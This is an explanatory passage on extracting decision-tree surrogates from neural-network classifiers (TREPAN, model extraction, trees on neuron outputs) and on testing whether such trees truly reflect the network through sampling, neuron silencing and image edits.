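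Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes TREPAN, a program from 1996 that builds a tree by querying the network as an oracle, a source that returns a label for any input. An ordinary tree learner has fewer examples at deeper nodes, so TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the way to a node and has the network label them. It considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing each split.

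TREPAN expands the node where agreement with the network has the most room to improve. It scores each node $n$ by

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\big)$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node. A node that 20% of inputs reach and that agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.02. A node that only 5% reach scores 0.025 if it agrees on just half, so TREPAN expands it first.

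Its splits have the form "at least $m$ of these $n$ conditions hold", such as "at least two of these three top pixels are bright". The toy split's weighted sum tests nearly the same condition as this example.

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks with 13 to 64 features, using networks with one hidden layer. The trees had at most 15 tests and agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples. For heart disease, the network was right 84.5% of the time and the tree 81.8%, so they could have agreed on as few as 66.3% of examples. They agreed on 94.1%, which is evidence that the tree follows the network. Two very accurate digit classifiers could agree that often simply because both are usually right. The tree also reproduced many of the network's mistakes.

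In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) generate inputs from a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the training data. The mixture consists of several bell-shaped clouds of points, each with its own centre and spread along every feature. To split a leaf, they draw new points from the part of the mixture that satisfies the leaf's tests, label them with the classifier and pick the single-feature test with the best Gini score.

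Bastani and colleagues draw all their points inside the leaf. An older method, born-again trees, draws points from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the leaf. The gain over the older method is largest deep in the tree, because if every test divides the points evenly, a leaf eight levels down keeps one point in 256.

They prove that with enough samples the tree converges to the one that greedy splitting would produce from unlimited data, provided no two splits tie for best. This makes the extracted tree more repeatable. They extracted ten trees from the same model of diabetes risk and counted how often corresponding nodes had exactly the same test. With 20,000 samples per node, an average of 67% matched, compared with 25% for born-again trees.

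Querying the classifier could also make the tree's choice of pixel within a group more repeatable. In the earlier example, the choice between two neighbouring pixels depended on only ten training images, which split six to four. One could generate 1,000 such images and query the classifier on them, which would make a real 60 to 40 preference easy to detect. That preference would also come from the classifier's own outputs.

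The theorem guarantees only convergence to the best greedy tree of a given size, which may match the classifier poorly. In twelve comparisons, none of which used images, the trees of Bastani and colleagues always had higher fidelity than CART's, though often by a small margin (0.956 against 0.949 for a network that detects breast cancer).

### Why realistic images are hard to sample

TREPAN samples each feature separately from the values that feature takes in the training data. With pixels, this produces images that look like random noise. Suppose two neighbouring pixels on a stroke always match in the training images, and each is bright in half of them. When TREPAN samples them separately, they match only half the time, and ten such pairs all match in only one image out of 1,024.

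A mixture of Gaussians is a little better, because each Gaussian can be centred on a recognisable digit. But Bastani and colleagues vary each feature independently around the centre, so a sampled nine would look like a blurred average nine with random noise in each pixel. Real nines vary in slant and thickness, which change many pixels together.

Adding noise to real records has a similar problem. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* tests this with census data, where most people have neither a capital gain nor a capital loss. Gaussian noise around zero makes each of these figures negative half the time, though neither can be negative, and about 73% of the generated records broke at least one such physical limit. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help. In an MNIST image, several hundred background pixels are exactly 0, so noise would push about half of them below 0. Setting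 those to 0 would still leave the other half as grey speckle.

The network's training data contained no speckled images, so its output for them may have little to do with how it classifies digits. A tree fitted to speckled images would use many of its splits to reproduce that output.

Fidelity on one set of inputs is also a poor guide to fidelity on another. In the experiment with two features, squared disagreement near the points to be explained was about twice that over the whole neighbourhood (0.1094 against 0.0536). Only 4.3% of the test points lay that close, so they had little effect on the overall figure. A digit tree's score on samples that are mostly speckle or mostly easy digits will similarly hide how well the tree matches the classifier on a nine with a nearly open top.

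Oblique splits make it harder to generate inputs that reach a given node. TREPAN and the method of Bastani and colleagues can draw features one at a time because each test on the path restricts only a few of them in a simple way. Craven and Shavlik even forbid some combinations of tests so that finding a valid input stays easy. An oblique split tests a weighted sum of pixels, so it restricts dozens of them jointly. It would probably be easier to start from real images that reach the node and change them slightly.

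Another option, which Frosst and Hinton suggest, is to use unlabelled photographs or train a program to generate realistic images. Both avoid the speckle, but they can also leave out images worth running through the classifier. If the generator has learned that ink in the top corners never goes with ink between them, it will never produce the full top row that separates P from Q. Good classifiers agree on realistic images and differ on unrealistic ones, which nobody trained them for. A digit with one stroke moved or redrawn is probably the best compromise.

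### Agreement without the same variables

In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared twelve ways of simplifying a random forest, a large collection of trees that vote. They warn that a method can closely reproduce the forest's predictions while relying on different variables. This contradicts the earlier assumption by Bastani and colleagues that a tree that approximates a model well enough "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model".

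For classification, a method that extracts a short list of rules had the best overall results on real datasets. In simulations, however, a method that picks one tree from the forest came closest to using the same variables as the whole forest. That tree is an actual part of the model, though a small one.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* reports the same result for linear surrogates of a random forest. Shuffling the features used to fit a surrogate changed its most important feature in 16% to 20% of cases, while drawing a new sample changed it in 8%. The surrogate's disagreement with the forest on held-out records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, so measuring agreement would not have shown which surrogate had the right feature.

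Theoretical work also supports looking inside the model. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that turns certain networks into decision trees in polynomial time. The algorithm is faster than the best known methods for learning a tree from examples or queries because it uses the network's internal structure as well as its outputs.

### Putting the tree inside the network

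Hada and colleagues replace a network's final layers with sparse oblique trees trained on neuron outputs, so the tree's features come from the classifier. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán build the same kind of tree for Fashion-MNIST, but train it on the network's predictions instead of the true labels.

The trees are small and nearly as accurate as the layers they replace:

| Network and images | Neurons at the cut | Nodes in the tree | Tree's test error | Network's test error |
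|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, MNIST | 800 | 27 | 1.67% | 0.61% |
| VGG16, 16 kinds of photograph | 8,192 | 39 | 7.90% | 6.79% |
| LeNet-5, Fashion-MNIST | 400 | 23 | 11.7% | about 1 point lower |

Hada and colleagues got the error of a tree on MNIST pixels down to about 5% with a larger, messier tree. Ordinary single-feature trees did badly even on neurons, where a CART tree with 1,381 nodes still had a test error of 21.2% on the VGG16 neurons.

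One control experiment suggests that individual neurons are a sensible unit for these rules. Hada and colleagues rotated the VGG16 outputs so that each new feature combined all the old ones without losing information. Without a sparsity penalty, the tree did exactly as well as before. When the penalty forced it to use few features, its error rose to 11.3%. Small groups of the original neurons evidently carry information about particular classes that small groups of arbitrary mixtures lack.

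### Switching neurons off

A good match at the cut doesn't prove that the network's final layers use the same neurons as the tree. Hada and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and tested it by changing neuron outputs inside the network.

They use the tree to choose which neurons to silence. As described earlier, setting the outputs with weights of one sign to zero sends every image down the same branch of a split. To steer all images to the leaf for "Siberian husky", they follow the path to that leaf, silence the neurons that would lead an image off it, and add small positive values to some of the remaining neurons. Arithmetic guarantees that the tree then returns "husky" for every image, so the real test is to pass the same altered outputs to the network's original final layers, which weren't used to choose the neurons.

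The network's output nearly always changed as the tree predicted. Masks designed to steer every image to one chosen class worked for all 16 classes of photograph and all ten digits, on both training and test images. The masks depended on only about 200 of the 8,192 neurons in VGG16 and about 40 of the 800 in LeNet5. Other masks swap one class for its neighbour in the tree. In a shorter version of the paper, Hada and colleagues show these masks changing the network's label from fire engine to school bus and from container ship to speedboat, although a few images ended up in some third class. Masks meant to stop the network from ever returning a given class worked less well, and some images kept their old label.

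They also silenced every VGG16 neuron that the tree doesn't use, 83% of the total, and the network's predictions stayed essentially the same.

This is much better evidence than agreement on labels, because the tree had to predict the effect of a change the network had never undergone. It also covers every image in the dataset, whereas many papers show a few selected examples. But it doesn't establish that the network works like the tree. Silencing whatever favours the other 15 classes would push many different classifiers towards "husky", whether or not they make their decisions in the tree's order. And if the network still works without 83% of its neurons, those neurons may be spare copies that it uses when they're available.

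The experiments would also be more convincing if they compared the chosen neurons with other sets of the same size. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) show how to do this in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, using a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. They fitted small trees to predict each neuron's output from the board position. For each square, they set to zero the neurons whose trees matched one pattern that makes a move there legal. They then compared positions that had this pattern with positions where a different pattern made the same move legal.

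Outside the central 16 squares, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the matching pattern and in 0.76% of the others. The neurons therefore mattered much more for the pattern in the rule than for the square in general. But even with the matching pattern, the probability usually did not fall that far, so Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of predicting the move.

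### From neurons back to the image

Rules about neurons are harder to read than rules about pixels. The VGG16 tree uses 1,366 neurons in 19 splits, or at least 72 per split on average, and readers can't picture what a numbered neuron responds to. Hada and colleagues say that what such groups of neurons represent is an open research problem. One attempt to solve it is VisionLogic, which has people name the image regions that a neuron depends on.

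Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán answer a simpler question, which is where a neuron can look. In a convolutional network, each neuron receives input from one patch of the image, called its receptive field, and the network's layout determines which. If $R_j$ is the receptive field of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight at a split, one can give every pixel $u$ a density

$$d(u) = \sum_j |w_j| \, \mathbb{1}[u \in R_j]$$

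Overlaying the density on the image shows which areas a split depends on most. A pixel with zero density can't affect the split, which is a stronger guarantee than most saliency maps provide.

One split in their Fashion-MNIST tree separates sneakers from bags with 32 of the 400 neurons. The density is highest at the top left, where a bag has a corner and a sneaker has a gap above the toe. For another split, between trousers and T-shirts, the density is concentrated in the gap between the trouser legs. The sneaker-bag split handles only 359 of the 6,000 bags in the training set because earlier splits send the rest elsewhere, so its map concerns an unusual minority of bags that resemble shoes.

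The maps are also coarse. In a standard LeNet-5 with 400 neurons at this point, a receptive field measures up to 16 by 16 pixels, about a third of the image. Many overlapping fields can narrow the area down, but the map still doesn't show what a neuron responds to there, such as an edge, a texture or brightness.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán then edited an image of an oddly shaped bag that both the network and the tree had classified as a shoe. They saw from the map that the bag had no corner at the top left. After they drew one in, both models classified it correctly. Pixel rules need this kind of check, but this one covers a single image.

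### Checking a pixel rule on the classifier

Anyone who can run the classifier can test a pixel rule on it directly, however the tree was trained. They edit the pixel group so that the tree's output changes, then check whether the classifier's output changes too. They also edit pixels with zero weight, which should change neither output.

The nine on the 5 by 5 grid shows why one edit isn't enough. A third classifier, R, could return "nine" if all three top pixels are brighter than 0.3. P, Q and R all label the original nine and four correctly.

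| Edit to the nine | Tree | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the three top pixels | Four | Four | Nine | Four |
| Fill in the two top corners | Nine | Nine | Four | Nine |
| Halve the brightness of the three top pixels | Four | Four | Nine | Nine |

Erasing the pixels shows that Q never used them. R passes both that test and the corner test, and only dimming the stroke shows that it follows a different rule. It depends on the same pixels as the tree but doesn't add them up. For a real network, an edit like dimming is the most informative. Erasing the top of a nine more or less turns it into a four, so any good classifier should change its output. A dimmed nine is still obviously a nine, so a classifier will change its output as the tree does only if it shares the tree's weakness.

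Labels are a blunt measure for this, since a network can become much less sure of a nine without changing its label. It's better to record the log-odds of the two classes, $\log(p_9 / p_4)$, before and after each edit. If an edit changes pixel $j$ by $\Delta x_j$, the tree's sum changes by

$$\Delta s = \sum_j w_j \, \Delta x_j$$

Repeating this on a few hundred nines, with edits of different sizes and in different places, shows how closely the change in log-odds follows $\Delta s$. Some of the edits with zero weight should fall on the digit's other strokes, with the same total change in brightness. Otherwise, the result may only show that the network reacts to missing ink.

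A perfect match is unlikely. Hada and colleagues report that masks meant to work for nearly all images are far less successful on pixels than on neurons, though a pixel mask may work for a particular image. A neuron near the end of the network already combines evidence from many pixels, whereas changing a few pixels leaves the network plenty of other evidence for the original class.

The same edits can be used to compare trees. Suppose one tree is trained on the labels and another on the classifier's probabilities, and both agree with the classifier on 95% of ordinary images. Edits that change the two trees' sums differently can show which tree better matches the change in the classifier's log-odds. If the label-trained tree matches it just as well, training on the classifier's probabilities has not made the rules a better description of the classifier.
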